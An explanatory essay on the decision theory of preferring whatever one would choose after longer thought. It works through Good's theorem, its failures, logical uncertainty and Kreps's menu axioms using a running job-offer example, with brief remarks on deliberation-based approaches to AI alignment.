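# Preferring what one would choose after longer thought: coherence, and specification for an AI

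## What it means to prefer the option one would pick after more thought

Decision theory is the study of how a person's preferences, beliefs and choices ought to fit together. Most of its examples are preferences between things, such as two jobs, or a safe investment and a risky one. But people also care how they arrive at a choice, and they often want whatever they would choose after thinking longer. Economists and moral philosophers have studied this preference. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, have studied it more recently.

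Suppose Marta has two job offers, one to teach at a school near her flat and a better-paid one from a publisher in another city. She leans slightly towards the school, but she doesn't trust that preference because the offers came only two days ago and she has never seen the publisher's office. She would be fairly content to get either contract this evening, but she would most like to get whichever one she would pick after a month's thought.

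An *option* is anything a person could choose or receive. Marta's third thing is a *deferring option*, or D for short, which means getting whichever available option one would pick after a stated deliberation. The deliberation has to be stated because a month of thinking alone and a month that includes a visit to the publisher could end differently, and would then make two different Ds. A deliberation's *verdict* is the choice or rating it ends in. An *idealised deliberation* is thinking under better conditions than the actual ones. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, list the usual conditions as rational reflection, full information, no pressure and enough time. They add that favouring these conditions is itself a preference about one's preferences. Some people would reject them because they feel that their true wishes come out in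 the heat of the moment.

### Preference, utility and coherence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines *preferring* A to B as judging A more desirable or more choice-worthy than B. To be *indifferent* is to judge them equally so. Many economists instead define a person's preferences as whatever her choices reveal. That definition fits Marta poorly, because she already has views but has not chosen yet.

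*Utility* is a number for how desirable an option is to someone. The numbers come from the person's preferences between gambles. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok is 3/4. The end points are arbitrary (with 1 and 5, Bangkok would be 4), but once they are chosen, the traveller's preferences determine the other numbers. The *expected utility* of an uncertain option is the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If Marta's school job has a utility of 60 and the job at the publisher 50, a fair coin toss between them has an expected utility of 55.

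A *menu* is a set of options from which one will choose later. While both offers are open, Marta holds the menu {A, B}. This is close to having D but not quite the same, because a menu doesn't determine how she will choose from it. She might think for a month, or she might forget about the offers and decide in a temper on the last evening.

Preferences are *coherent* when they meet specified consistency conditions, including two basic ones, completeness and transitivity. Completeness requires that for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if she considers B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, she also considers C at least as good as A. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has cyclic preferences. She would pay to trade C for B, then B for A, then A for C, and end up with the option she started with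 and less money.

### The puzzle

Marta ranks D first, A second and B third. This ranking has no gaps or cycles, so it meets both basic conditions. But D always gives her either job A or job B, so it is unclear how D can be better than both.

The theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey makes the difficulty exact. In Jeffrey's theory the desirability of any prospect is the average of the desirabilities of the ways it could come true, each weighted by its probability given that prospect. D can come true in two ways. If *p* is the probability that Marta would end up picking the school, then

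desirability of D = 60*p* + 50(1 − *p*) = 50 + 10*p*.

At *p* = 0.7 this gives 57. It reaches 60 only at *p* = 1, when she is certain to pick the school and could equally well take it tonight. No value of *p* puts D above A, so if Marta rates D at 65, either she or the calculation is wrong.

In Jeffrey's theory, the general condition behind this is called Averaging. If two propositions cannot both be true, and the second is at least as desirable as the first, then "one or the other" must be no worse than the first and no better than the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this as the requirement that nothing be strictly better, or strictly worse, than all its possible realisations. The condition is hard to dispute in ordinary cases. For example, someone who prefers owning "a cat or a dog" to owning a cat, and also to owning a dog, seems confused.

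Menus raise the same difficulty. If a menu is only as good as the best thing on it, then {A, B} is worth 60 to Marta, the same as the school job alone, and she has no reason to keep the publisher's offer open. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who value menus differently, and for whom two sets of options combined may be strictly better than either set. So a preference for flexibility is at least orderly enough for a mathematical theory, though that alone does not make it sensible.

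Apart from arithmetic, the calculation relies only on the premise that the school job is worth 60 whether Marta receives it tonight or in a month because she has thought about it and picked it. The standard reply, that thinking teaches her something about the jobs, is an objection to that premise.

### Waiting for the verdict or predicting it

A person can get what D offers in two ways. In *actual deferral*, she deliberates first and then acts on her conclusion. For example, Marta asks both employers for a month, visits the publisher, talks to some teachers, and signs with the employer she has settled on. In *predicted deferral*, she acts now on a prediction of what she would conclude. Suppose the school wants an answer by midnight. Marta's sister, who has watched her agonise over decisions for thirty years, tells her that Marta would go back and forth for weeks and then choose the school,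 so Marta signs with the school that night.

If Marta waits a month to decide, an offer may lapse, or she may change in ways that have little to do with thinking. Relying on her sister's prediction avoids the delay, but the prediction can be wrong. If the sister is right four times in five, Marta has a one in five chance of getting the job she would not have picked after a month of thought. She will probably never discover the error, because she will not have done the thinking that would have exposed it.

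A restaurant example in Scanlon's *The Significance of Choice* (1986) helps explain when either kind of deferral is worth having. Scanlon likes his meal to depend on his response to the menu, mostly because that response predicts well what he will enjoy. This reason for valuing choice is conditional, because his response is a worse predictor if he does not know the cuisine, is drunk, or is keen to impress his companions with his French. It is also relative, because it depends on how reliable the other ways of selecting a dish are.

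Marta's choice tonight is a poor predictor of which job will suit her, because she knows little about one of them. A month's thought would put her in a better position to choose. Alternatively, she could rely on her sister's forecast of what she would choose after that month. If the forecast is a better predictor than her own choice tonight, Marta has a reason to follow it even though she could choose for herself.

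### Attitudes that look like a preference for D

Marta does prefer D, so the puzzle remains. She is not just indifferent between the jobs, because she would be dismayed to have a coin toss decide. If she were indifferent, she would have no use for a month's thought. By Averaging, if A and B are equally desirable, then "A or B" is exactly as desirable as each, so a coin toss tonight would do as well as anything.

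Perhaps she wants to put off the awkward phone call in which she turns down an employer. We could offer her a month's delay during which she would be too busy to think about the jobs, so that she would then have to choose on what she knows today. Someone who dreads the call would gladly accept, but someone who wants D would see little point in the delay.

The wish to do the choosing oneself is the attitude hardest to separate from a preference for D. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found that a large majority of their subjects valued the right to decide beyond any benefit it brought them. Freundt, Herz and Kopp, in *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026), isolated the wish more simply. They first had each participant make ten choices between pairs of lotteries, keeping one lottery the same and adjusting the top prize of the other, to construct a pair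 between which that person was indifferent. They then measured how much the person would pay to pick from this pair herself instead of letting somebody else pick for her. Since she considered the two lotteries equally good, picking could not get her a better one, so any amount she paid was for the picking itself.

Of 1,422 people, 53.8% would pay something to choose for themselves, 19.1% would pay nothing either way, and 27.1% would pay to have someone else choose. The average price was 5.0% of the expected value at stake. It was 5.6% among the roughly half of participants whose answers were highly consistent, so imprecise measurement of the indifference point is unlikely to explain the result. The average price fell by half when the alternative was a coin toss instead of another person, which suggests that people were paying partly to stop someone else from deciding for them. Freundt and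 colleagues acknowledge that lotteries are a narrow test, and the figures for jobs could be quite different.

If the act of choosing is worth an extra amount *d* to Marta, part of the puzzle has an uninteresting explanation. Suppose *d* is 8. Actual deferral is then worth 57 + 8 = 65, which is more than the 60 of having the school job handed to her, but thinking contributes nothing to the gain. Many people who ask for more time probably do so partly because they value choosing. The puzzle is about the case where *d* is zero, and predicted deferral can identify that case. Suppose Marta's sister were never wrong. If Marta wanted only D, she would take her sister's answer tonight and save herself the month. If she also wanted to do the choosing, she would feel that she had lost something, even if she got the right contract.

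### Whether the verdict reveals what is better or makes it so

Suppose that after the month Marta's verdict is for the publisher. This could count in the publisher's favour in two ways. On the *evidential reading*, the verdict is evidence about what is already better for her. If the publisher's hours would ruin her sleep, that is true before she has thought about it, and a month of asking people who work there is a decent way to find out. On the *constitutive reading*, the verdict makes an option better for her. A plausible case is which of two songs she should have at her birthday party, since there may be no fact about which is better beyond which one she would favour after hearing both properly.

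*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) defends a constitutive view of well-being, on which the right sort of desires, usually informed ones, make things good for a person rather than merely track what is good for them. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, but if he would love it once he tried it, eating it would benefit him.

The two readings can agree about every choice and still differ over whether a verdict can be mistaken. On the evidential reading, even excellent deliberation can reach the wrong verdict, just as a careful doctor can misdiagnose a patient. On the other reading, the verdict of the right deliberation is what makes an option better, so that verdict can't be wrong. Mistakes can come only from running the wrong deliberation or predicting the right one badly.

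Sobel is answering an objection from the philosopher David Enoch, who asks why anyone with a constitutive view should care about improving the deliberation. People put a fresh battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, a watch with a flat battery would work just as well. By analogy, preferring a month's thought to a hunch seems to presuppose a right answer that one is trying to reach by thinking.

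Sobel replies that better conditions have another purpose, which is to show the person what she is reacting to. Someone carefully testing which ice cream is her favourite would have her cleanse her palate between flavours, keep her hunger constant and vary the order. Those precautions make sense even if being her favourite is just a matter of her liking it best. This seems right for ice cream but is less clear for jobs, where some of what Marta wants to know, such as the hours and the pay in ten years, does not depend on her attitudes, and some of it may.

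### Deliberation as a way to find out what people want

Alignment researchers came to these questions because an AI meant to do what people want needs some account of what that is, and nobody can write down a full one. Watching people is not enough either. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that one cannot learn both a person's preferences and how rational she is from her behaviour without further assumptions about what she ought to do. For example, a man who finishes a packet of biscuits may have wanted them all, or may have wanted only three and lacked the will to stop.

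One response is to use philosophy to settle what a person's "actual preferences" are, or at least to work out how philosophy makes progress and proceed from there. Another is to let people deliberate for a long time under good conditions, or to approximate the result, and have the AI act on their conclusion. In the simplest version of this approach, a group of people thinks, perhaps for years. Other versions would run simulations of human brains at high speed, have two AIs argue in front of a human judge, or have a machine predict what a person would say after a week of thought.

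These proposals differ over whether the thinking happens in human brains, and whether it ends in a stated verdict or only shows in how the system behaves. They also differ over whether one person deliberates or everybody does, and whether anyone may review and veto the verdict. Few contain much argument that long human deliberation would end well, though people who think for a long time, alone or in groups, can get stuck or go badly wrong.

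Most of these schemes lean towards predicted deferral because of time limits. An AI that has to act this afternoon cannot wait decades for people to reach a verdict, so it must estimate that verdict, as Marta did with her sister's. Under actual deferral, the AI may also influence the verdict it is waiting for. Franklin and colleagues point out that systems built to serve people's preferences, such as the recommendation engines on large platforms, also change those preferences. If Marta spends her month talking the jobs over with an AI, the verdict she brings back may be partly the AI's doing.

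## Why the preference is consistent when thinking teaches something

The calculation that put D below the school job valued the publisher's job at 50 however Marta came to have it. But her rating of 50 is an average over two possibilities, that the work would suit her and that it wouldn't, and she doesn't know which is true. If she would learn which from a month's thought, she would take the publisher's job only if the work suited her, and that is a better prospect than signing with the publisher tonight.

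Suppose, in rounder numbers, that the school job is worth 5 whatever happens, and the publisher's job is worth 10 if the work suits Marta and 0 if it doesn't. She thinks the two cases are equally likely, and she would learn which is true by thinking for a month.

| Option | The publisher suits her (probability ½) | The publisher doesn't suit her (probability ½) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
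| A: the school job tonight | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B: the publisher's job tonight | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| D: whichever she would pick after a month | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |

In both states D gives Marta the better of the two jobs. It is never worse than A or B, and it is better than A in one state and better than B in the other. Decision theorists say that D *dominates* the other two. Its expected utility is 7.5 at even odds, and it has the highest expected utility of the three as long as Marta gives both states some probability.

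This is consistent with Averaging, because D's value of 7.5 lies between the values of the two ways D can come true. After a month, Marta picks either the publisher, which is worth 10, or the school, which is worth 5. The earlier calculation mistakenly used tonight's value of the publisher's job for the case in which she picks it after thinking, even though her picking it would be good news about the job. Similarly, someone can consistently prefer "whichever of the two doesn't make me sneeze" both to owning a cat and to owning a dog.

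Even Marta's rating of 65 for D can be right. If the publisher's job is equally likely to turn out to be worth 70 or 30, it is worth 50 tonight. D then gives her either 70 from the publisher's job or 60 from the school's, which averages 65.

### How reliable the verdict must be

A month's thought can also mislead. Let *q* be the probability that Marta's verdict is for the better job, and let it be the same in both states. If the publisher suits her, D gives her 10 with probability *q* and 5 otherwise, which comes to 5 + 5*q*. If the publisher doesn't suit her, D gives her 5 with probability *q* and 0 otherwise, which comes to 5*q*. So

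expected utility of D = ½(5 + 5*q*) + ½(5*q*) = 2.5 + 5*q*.

At *q* = 0.8 this is 6.5. At *q* = ½ it is 5, the same as either job, because a verdict that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss. Below ½, D is worse than both jobs. D also no longer dominates when *q* is below 1, since a wrong verdict could put Marta in the unsuitable job when the school would have given her 5, so any case for D then depends on expected utility.

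The threshold is one half because the odds are even. If Marta puts the probability that the publisher will suit her at *s*, B is worth 10*s* and D is worth 5*s* + 5*q*. D then beats the school only if *q* is greater than 1 − *s*, and beats the publisher only if *q* is greater than *s*. Someone who is 90% sure about the publisher needs a verdict that is right more than 90% of the time. The verdict has to be right more often than her own choice tonight would be. This condition quantifies Scanlon's point about choosing from a menu.

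Relying on a forecast of the verdict lowers the accuracy further. Suppose the odds are even again, the verdict would be right four times in five, and Marta's sister forecasts it correctly four times in five, with unrelated errors. Her forecast favors the better job when she and the verdict are both right or both wrong, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Signing according to her forecast is worth 5.9, which is less than the 6.5 from waiting a month but more than either job.

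All this assumes, as the evidential reading does, that a verdict can be right or wrong. On the constitutive reading, the verdict of the right deliberation has *q* = 1 by definition, and the two states differ only in which verdict Marta would reach. The table still applies, but *q* now measures how closely her actual month of thought, or her sister's forecast of it, matches that deliberation.

### Good's theorem

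The statistician I. J. Good proved a general version of this result in 1967. The philosopher Brian Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Frank Ramsey had already sketched the idea in two manuscript pages in the 1920s.

Suppose a person must choose one of several acts and can first learn, without any loss of utility, which of several possible pieces of evidence is true. According to Good's theorem, learning before choosing never has lower expected utility than choosing now. It has higher expected utility unless one act would be best whichever piece of evidence is true.

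The proof is short. Write P(E) for the probability of learning E, U(*f*) for the expected utility of an act *f* today, and U(*f* | E) for its expected utility after learning E. Today's value of an act is the average of its later values:

U(*f*) = Σ P(E) U(*f* | E), where the sum runs over the possible pieces of evidence.

Let *f*\* be the best act today. Whatever E turns out to be, the best act at that point is at least as good as *f*\*, because *f*\* is still available. So

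Σ P(E) max U(*f* | E) ≥ Σ P(E) U(*f*\* | E) = U(*f*\*).

The left side is the value of learning first, and the right side is the value of choosing now. They are equal only if *f*\* remains a best act after every possible E. Informally, evidence that takes nothing to obtain can't lower the expected value of one's choice, because one can always ignore the evidence.

Suppose the publisher's job is as likely to suit Marta as not, and her evidence is a visit that gives the right impression four times in five. After a good impression, she thinks the job has an 80% chance of suiting her, values it at 8 and takes it. After a bad impression, she values it at 2 and takes the school instead, which is worth 5 to her. The two impressions are equally likely, so the average value of her choice is 6.5, which matches the result from the formula for D.

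But following a verdict can be worth less than hearing it and then choosing. Suppose Marta is 90% sure about the publisher, so that B is worth 9 tonight, and somebody who is right four times in five offers a verdict. Following it is worth 4.5 + 4 = 8.5. Hearing it and then choosing is worth 9, because after an unfavourable verdict the publisher would still have a 69% chance of suiting her, and she would sign anyway. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, draws this distinction for an AI that can submit its plans to a person for approval. Someone who defers gains information but gives up the option of disregarding it, and Good's proof depends on that option.

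So the theorem supports D only if the verdict takes account of everything Marta knew at the start. Her own verdict after a month should do this, since she doesn't lose her confidence in the publisher when she begins to think. A panel of strangers might leave out some of what she knew, and so might a version of Marta told to start from scratch.

### Where the theorem fails

Good assumed that learning changes only the person's beliefs. Skyrms illustrates a violation with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and uses it up by lighting it to check. Marta's inquiry could also spoil her options, if the publisher took offence at a month of questions. Good's proof also leaves out the time and effort that thinking takes and any change in what she values.

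The acts must also give no evidence about the state of the world, because Jeffrey's theory, which produced the original puzzle, values an act partly by what choosing it would indicate. Skyrms uses Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take a closed box alone or take it along with $1,000 in plain view. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that he would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that he would take both. If she offers him a free look inside before he chooses, a follower of Jeffrey's theory refuses, because he expects that after looking he would take both, which would be a sign that the closed box was empty. The theorem holds in the causal decision theory that Skyrms favours, provided the evidence bears only on the state of the world. Marta's case has no predictor, and whether the publisher would suit her doesn't depend on whether she signs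 tonight.

Neth collects failures that are harder to dismiss. One affects people who give bad outcomes more weight than they get in expected utility theory. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, a person starts with the value of the worst result and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by some function of the chance of doing at least that well. If the function squares that chance and Marta is 90% sure about the publisher, she now values that job at 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and would sign tonight.

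Suppose she is now offered the free judgement that is right four times in five. After an unfavourable one, the 69% chance that the job still suits her is worth only 4.8 on this way of counting, so she would switch to the school. Before hearing the judgement, she therefore has a 72% chance of ending with 10, a 26% chance of ending with 5 and a 2% chance of ending with 0. Together these are worth 0.98² × 5 + 0.72² × 5, or about 7.4, which is less than 8.1, so she would give something up to avoid hearing the judgement. As Neth explains, people with such preferences give special weight to the risk of misleading evidence, and here there is an 18% chance that a wrong judgement would lead her to give up a job that suits her.

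People with *imprecise probabilities*, who have a range of probabilities where expected utility theory requires a single number, can also have reason to avoid evidence. One common rule for them is to judge each act by its lowest expected utility across the range, and choose the act that does best. Suppose the publisher has exactly an even chance of suiting Marta, which gives signing with it an expected utility of 5, and the school is worth 4. By this rule she would sign with the publisher. A friend then offers an opinion, and Marta's range for the friend's accuracy runs from 0 to 1. If the friend approves of the publisher, the probability that the job suits her equals the friend's accuracy. The least favourable value is 0, so she takes the school. If the friend disapproves, the range is just as wide and she takes the school again. Marta therefore has reason to avoid hearing the opinion, since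 either answer would lead her to take the school, worth 4, over the publisher, which she now values at 5.

*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) proves that perfect information never has negative value under this worst-case rule. The harm comes from partial evidence of unknown quality combined with the freedom to reconsider. If Marta could commit tonight to signing with the publisher whatever her friend says, hearing her friend's opinion would do no harm.

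Many decision theorists take such results as objections to the unusual preferences, not to free information. That reply is fairly persuasive for the worst-case rule, where a worthless opinion scares Marta out of a choice she was content with. But it is unavailable when the failure arises within expected utility theory itself, and Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* identifies such a failure. Good assumed that the person is certain she will update by *conditionalisation*, meaning that her probabilities after learning E will be the ones she now holds supposing E. Hardly anyone should be certain of that. People commit well-known fallacies and can have strokes, and exact conditionalisation is computationally intractable, so AI systems will at best approximate it.

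In one of Neth's examples, Ann can watch one toss of a coin of unknown bias before betting on the next. She thinks the second toss has a two-thirds chance of matching the first. If she reacts properly to the first toss, she will make a small bet with an expected gain of 1/3. If she overreacts, she will make a reckless bet with an expected loss of 2. If her probability of overreacting is *ε*, watching has an expected value of (1 − *ε*)/3 − 2*ε*, which is negative once *ε* exceeds 1/7. Neth also proves more generally that any positive probability of failing to conditionalise makes free information harmful for some set of options, as long as the errors aren't correlated with which act is best.

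This removes the blanket guarantee but doesn't show that thinking is usually a bad idea, since the options that cause trouble may be unusual. For example, if Marta's month of thought would lead her to the right job except for a probability *ε* of choosing the wrong one, D is worth 7.5 − 5*ε*, which is more than either job is worth until *ε* reaches one half. Ann does badly because she has a tempting option that is disastrous for someone who overreacts, and Marta has no such option.

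### Thinking without new evidence

So far Marta has learned by observing, for example by visiting the publisher's office. But people often think something over without observing anything new. Suppose she already has both contracts, the rents, the train fares and the tax tables, but has not yet worked out whether she could afford to live in the other city. She only needs an evening to do the arithmetic.

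Standard probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about the result of a calculation. If one claim implies another, the theory requires at least as much confidence in the second as in the first. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2, so an ideal reasoner must be as sure of it as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. This requirement is called *logical omniscience*. An ideal Marta would therefore already know how her sums come out. One of the two states in the table would have probability zero, D would be worth no more than the better of A and B, and her evening of calculation would be worth nothing.

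Some apparent gaps in logical knowledge are gaps in knowledge of language. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes knowing that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius without knowing that it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. These are the same fact, and the missing knowledge is about the Fahrenheit scale. Marta, however, understands every figure on her table but doesn't know the total. Her uncertainty is *logical uncertainty*, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) defines as uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs.

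To give thinking a value, we have to let people be unsure of logical truths without letting their probabilities become arbitrary. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) develops a proposal by Ian Hacking, in which a world is *personally possible* for someone if she hasn't yet ruled it out by observation, reasoning or some other means. A student halfway through a truth table may reasonably be unsure of a logical law, because she hasn't yet ruled out the worlds in which it is false. Her probabilities must still be consistent across the worlds that remain. Reasoning then works as observation does, by ruling out worlds.

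Marta's table has two columns again, one for each personally possible world. In one world the sums come out in the publisher's favour, and in the other they don't. One of these worlds is mathematically impossible, but she doesn't know which. If she gives each a probability of one half, spending the evening on the sums raises the expected value of her choice from 5 to 7.5, as a visit would. Pettigrew applies Good's theorem to this kind of logical learning to say when people deserve criticism for not having worked something out.

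*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) instead represents one mind by several sets of probabilities, each governing different choices, and lets new batches of obvious logical facts become available as attention shifts. Neither approach assumes that a reasonable person has already drawn every conclusion.

### Trusting one's later thoughts

Good's proof uses a list of possible pieces of evidence, which a thinker may be unable to write. Marta can hardly state the thought that will settle the matter before she has had it. Skyrms shows that she doesn't need to, as long as she trusts the probabilities she will reach by thinking. That means that, supposing she will end up giving a claim probability *x*, she now gives it probability *x*. Skyrms calls this condition M.

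To see why it suffices, let *s* again be the probability that the publisher suits her. Her best job is worth 5 or 10*s*, whichever is larger. On a graph, this value is flat up to *s* = ½ and then rises, so it never bends downwards. For any such curve, the average height at several points is at least the height at their average. Condition M implies that Marta's possible later probabilities average out to her present one, so her choice after thinking is worth, on average, at least as much as her choice tonight. Suppose thinking will move her from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chances. Her choice will then be worth 9 or 5, which averages 7, compared with 5 tonight. The argument is the same whether a visit, a calculation or a sudden insight changed her mind.

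Whether the preference is consistent depends on whether the person satisfies condition M, and sometimes people shouldn't. Ulysses expects the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks are safe, but he doesn't treat that future conviction as a reason to believe it now. Skyrms notes that a bettor can exploit anyone who violates condition M by selling her bets today and tomorrow that together are sure to lose. Still, it would be absurd for Ulysses to adopt the condition to avoid losing bets when he can keep his doubts and have himself tied to the mast. It seems better to treat condition M as describing the cases in which a person regards her coming change of mind as learning, rather than as a requirement on everybody.

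Skyrms adds that the whole deliberation must carry no penalty and be certain to end in a decision. He imagines a demon who is good at predicting choices and puts money in whichever of two boxes she expects the player not to choose. As soon as the player leans towards one box, the other looks better, so he may never choose. Someone who always accepted one more piece of free information would have the same problem. Setting a deadline, with a default choice that takes effect when it passes, would solve it.

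In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant and colleagues construct a reasoner with limited computing power that satisfies something like condition M. This reasoner, which they call a *logical inductor*, is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. They treat the probabilities as prices of bets that pay a dollar if the statement is true, and they require that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from those prices while risking only a limited loss. They prove that a program can meet this requirement, and that its probability today then approximately equals the probability it expects to have after thinking longer. They also extend the result from the truth of statements to expected values of quantities, which a comparison of options would need.

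A reasoner can expect her later probability to equal her present one on average and still have good reason not to trust it. Garrabrant and colleagues describe one who gives a claim probability one half and is sure that once she works out the answer, she will react insanely and believe the opposite. Her later probability will be 0 if the claim is true and 1 if it is false, which still averages one half. If Marta were like this, her verdict would have *q* = 0 and D would be worth 2.5, half the value of taking either job tonight. A further theorem rules this case out for logical inductors. Roughly, if such a program is told that it will later give a statement a probability above *p*, its present probability rises to at least about *p*.

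So something close to condition M is achievable without logical omniscience. But these theorems hold only in the long run, with poor guarantees about how long that is, and we can conclude little from them about one person who has a month to make one decision. A logical inductor also doesn't decide what to think about. Marta's confidence in her later judgement has to rest on more ordinary evidence, such as how her earlier long deliberations turned out.

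### Learning what one values

Marta may have done the sums and visited the office and still not know how much she cares about living near her friends. *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, by London and Mohseni (2025), gives a counterpart to Good's theorem for this kind of uncertainty. In their model, a person reflects on an option and comes to distinguish several ways of carrying it out. Their example is an arborist and a baker who quarrel over a rare orange until they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind.

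The theorem assumes a reflection principle, which says that a person's present rating of an option equals the rating she expects to give it after reflection. If Marta rates the publisher's job at 5 but expects to rate it at 7 on average once she has thought about it, then either she should raise her rating now or she doesn't trust the reflection. The theorem also assumes she thinks the finer versions of the option may differ in value. London and Mohseni prove that, under these two conditions, reflecting on one of her currently best options has strictly positive expected value.

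The gain in their theorem comes from being able to choose between more specific options. Suppose Marta realises that a job at the publisher could mean working on novels or on textbooks. She expects to value one at 8 and the other at 2, but doesn't yet know which. The job is worth 5 to her now, and reflection would let her ask for the version worth 8. If the publisher assigns new staff without regard to their preferences, she gets 5 on average even after reflection, so this source of gain disappears.

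Marta's preference for D can be consistent even without finer options. Suppose the two columns of the table stand for what she might find on reflection, with the publisher's job worth 10 to her in one and 0 in the other. If her possible later ratings average out to her present 5, the proof of Good's theorem still works with ratings in place of evidence, and D is again worth 7.5. The economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot, whom London and Mohseni cite, take a similar approach. They treat a person's values as an unknown quantity that she learns about.

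This requires Marta to put probabilities on considerations that haven't yet occurred to her, which she can probably do only roughly, by recalling how often reflection has changed her mind before. She also has to accept her later ratings as measuring what each job is worth to her now. London and Mohseni ensure this by limiting their model to reflection that makes a person's existing commitments more precise. If a month of lunches with publishers simply made Marta care more about money, a final rating of 10 would not be evidence of what the job was worth to her at the start.

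## Keeping the choice open and paying for thought

Marta can spend a month thinking only if both offers stay open, so in practice preferring D looks like preferring the menu {A, B}. If she is sure she will think and then take whichever job she rates higher, she values the menu and D equally. Economists' axioms for ranking menus come close to describing her preference.

### Kreps's axioms

Write X ≽ Y if a person likes menu X at least as much as menu Y, X ≻ Y if she strictly prefers X, and X ~ Y if she is indifferent. X ∪ Y is the menu containing all the options from both. Kreps starts from a complete and transitive ranking of menus and adds two axioms. Monotonicity requires that extra options never make a menu worse:

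if X includes every option in Y, then X ≽ Y.

The other axiom concerns useless additions. If adding Y to X gains her nothing, it must still gain her nothing after X has grown:

if X ~ X ∪ Y, then X ∪ Z ~ X ∪ Y ∪ Z for every menu Z.

Both axioms allow {A, B} to rank strictly above {A} and {B}. Kreps proved that a ranking of menus drawn from a finite set of options satisfies them exactly when we can find a list of possible future tastes *s*, and a utility *u*(*a*, *s*) for each option *a* under each taste, that reproduce the ranking through the formula

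V(X) = Σ max *u*(*a*, *s*), where the sum runs over tastes and the maximum over the options in X.

To find a menu's value, we take the value of its best option under each taste and add these values up. Marta's earlier table fits this formula once we multiply each entry by its probability of one half. The school then contributes 2.5 under both tastes, while the publisher contributes 5 under one and 0 under the other. So {A} and {B} are worth 5 each, and {A, B} is worth 5 + 2.5 = 7.5.

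The theorem shows only that Marta ranks menus as if she were unsure of her future tastes, not how likely she thinks each taste is. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, notes that representations of this type cannot separate tastes from beliefs about them. For example, the entries 2.5 and 5 could come from a one-half chance of valuing the jobs at 5 and 10, or from a one-quarter chance of valuing them at 10 and 20. So Marta's ranking of menus doesn't reveal how likely she thinks she is to end up at the publisher. Ahn and Sarver show that an observer who also sees her later choices can separate her tastes from her beliefs, and can check whether she anticipated those choices correctly.

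### People who don't want the larger menu

Someone with one settled ranking gains nothing from flexibility. If she prefers the school and knows she always will, then {A, B} ~ {A}.

Someone who fears temptation may even prefer the smaller menu. Suppose Marta expects the publisher's editor to take her to a flattering lunch, after which she would sign against her better judgement. She then has {A} ≻ {A, B}, which violates monotonicity, and she should ask the publisher to withdraw the offer. In a model of temptation by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, she may have this preference even if she expects to resist, because resisting is unpleasant. Regret can have the same effect. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) models a person who learns something before choosing but feels regret because she judges her choice against perfect hindsight, so an option she turns down can make the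 menu worse.

*Axiomatic Foundations of Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) offers a test for whether someone trusts her later self. Suppose she prefers *a* to *b*, and the value of each is already known. Given the paper's other axioms, if she is always indifferent between the menus {*a*} and {*a*, *b*}, her ranking is consistent with gathering costly information for her own use. If she strictly prefers {*a*} for some such pair, her ranking is consistent with gathering information to persuade a chooser with different aims. So if Marta would pay to remove a plainly worse third job from the menu, she sees her later self as someone to be managed, and it would be odd for her to want D.

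### When thinking has a price

Kreps's formula includes no charge for finding out which taste one has. In Ergin and Sarver (2010), in *A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation*, the person can choose how much to think, and thinking costs her something. They value a menu by

V(X) = max over G of ( E[ max over *a* in X of E[U(*a*) | G] ] − *c*(G) ).

Here G is a way of thinking, such as an evening of arithmetic or a month of visits, *c*(G) is its cost, and E[U(*a*) | G] is how good option *a* looks after it. Working from the inside of the formula outward, she takes the value of the option that looks best after thinking, averages it over the conclusions she might reach, and subtracts the cost. She then chooses the way of thinking with the highest result.

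Suppose a month's thought would tell Marta which job is better but reduce the value of her choice by *c*. Then {A, B} is worth 7.5 − *c* if she thinks and 5 if she doesn't, so she should think if *c* is below 2.5. If *c* is 3, she would sign at once, and the second offer would be worth nothing to her.

When thinking has a cost, Marta's ranking of menus can violate Kreps's axiom about useless additions. Suppose the publisher's job would suit her if she likes a busy office, and a third job, C, in an archive, would be worth 10 to her if she doesn't and 0 if she does. With a cost of 3, {A}, {A, B} and {A, C} are all worth 5, because neither addition justifies the thinking. But {A, B, C} is worth 10 − 3 = 7, since thinking would always lead her to a job worth 10. Adding the publisher's offer to the school alone therefore gains her nothing, but adding it when the archive is also available raises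 the menu's value from 5 to 7. In an earlier paper, which Ergin and Sarver summarise, Ergin proved that for menus drawn from a finite set of options, monotonicity is the only restriction that costly thinking places on her ranking.

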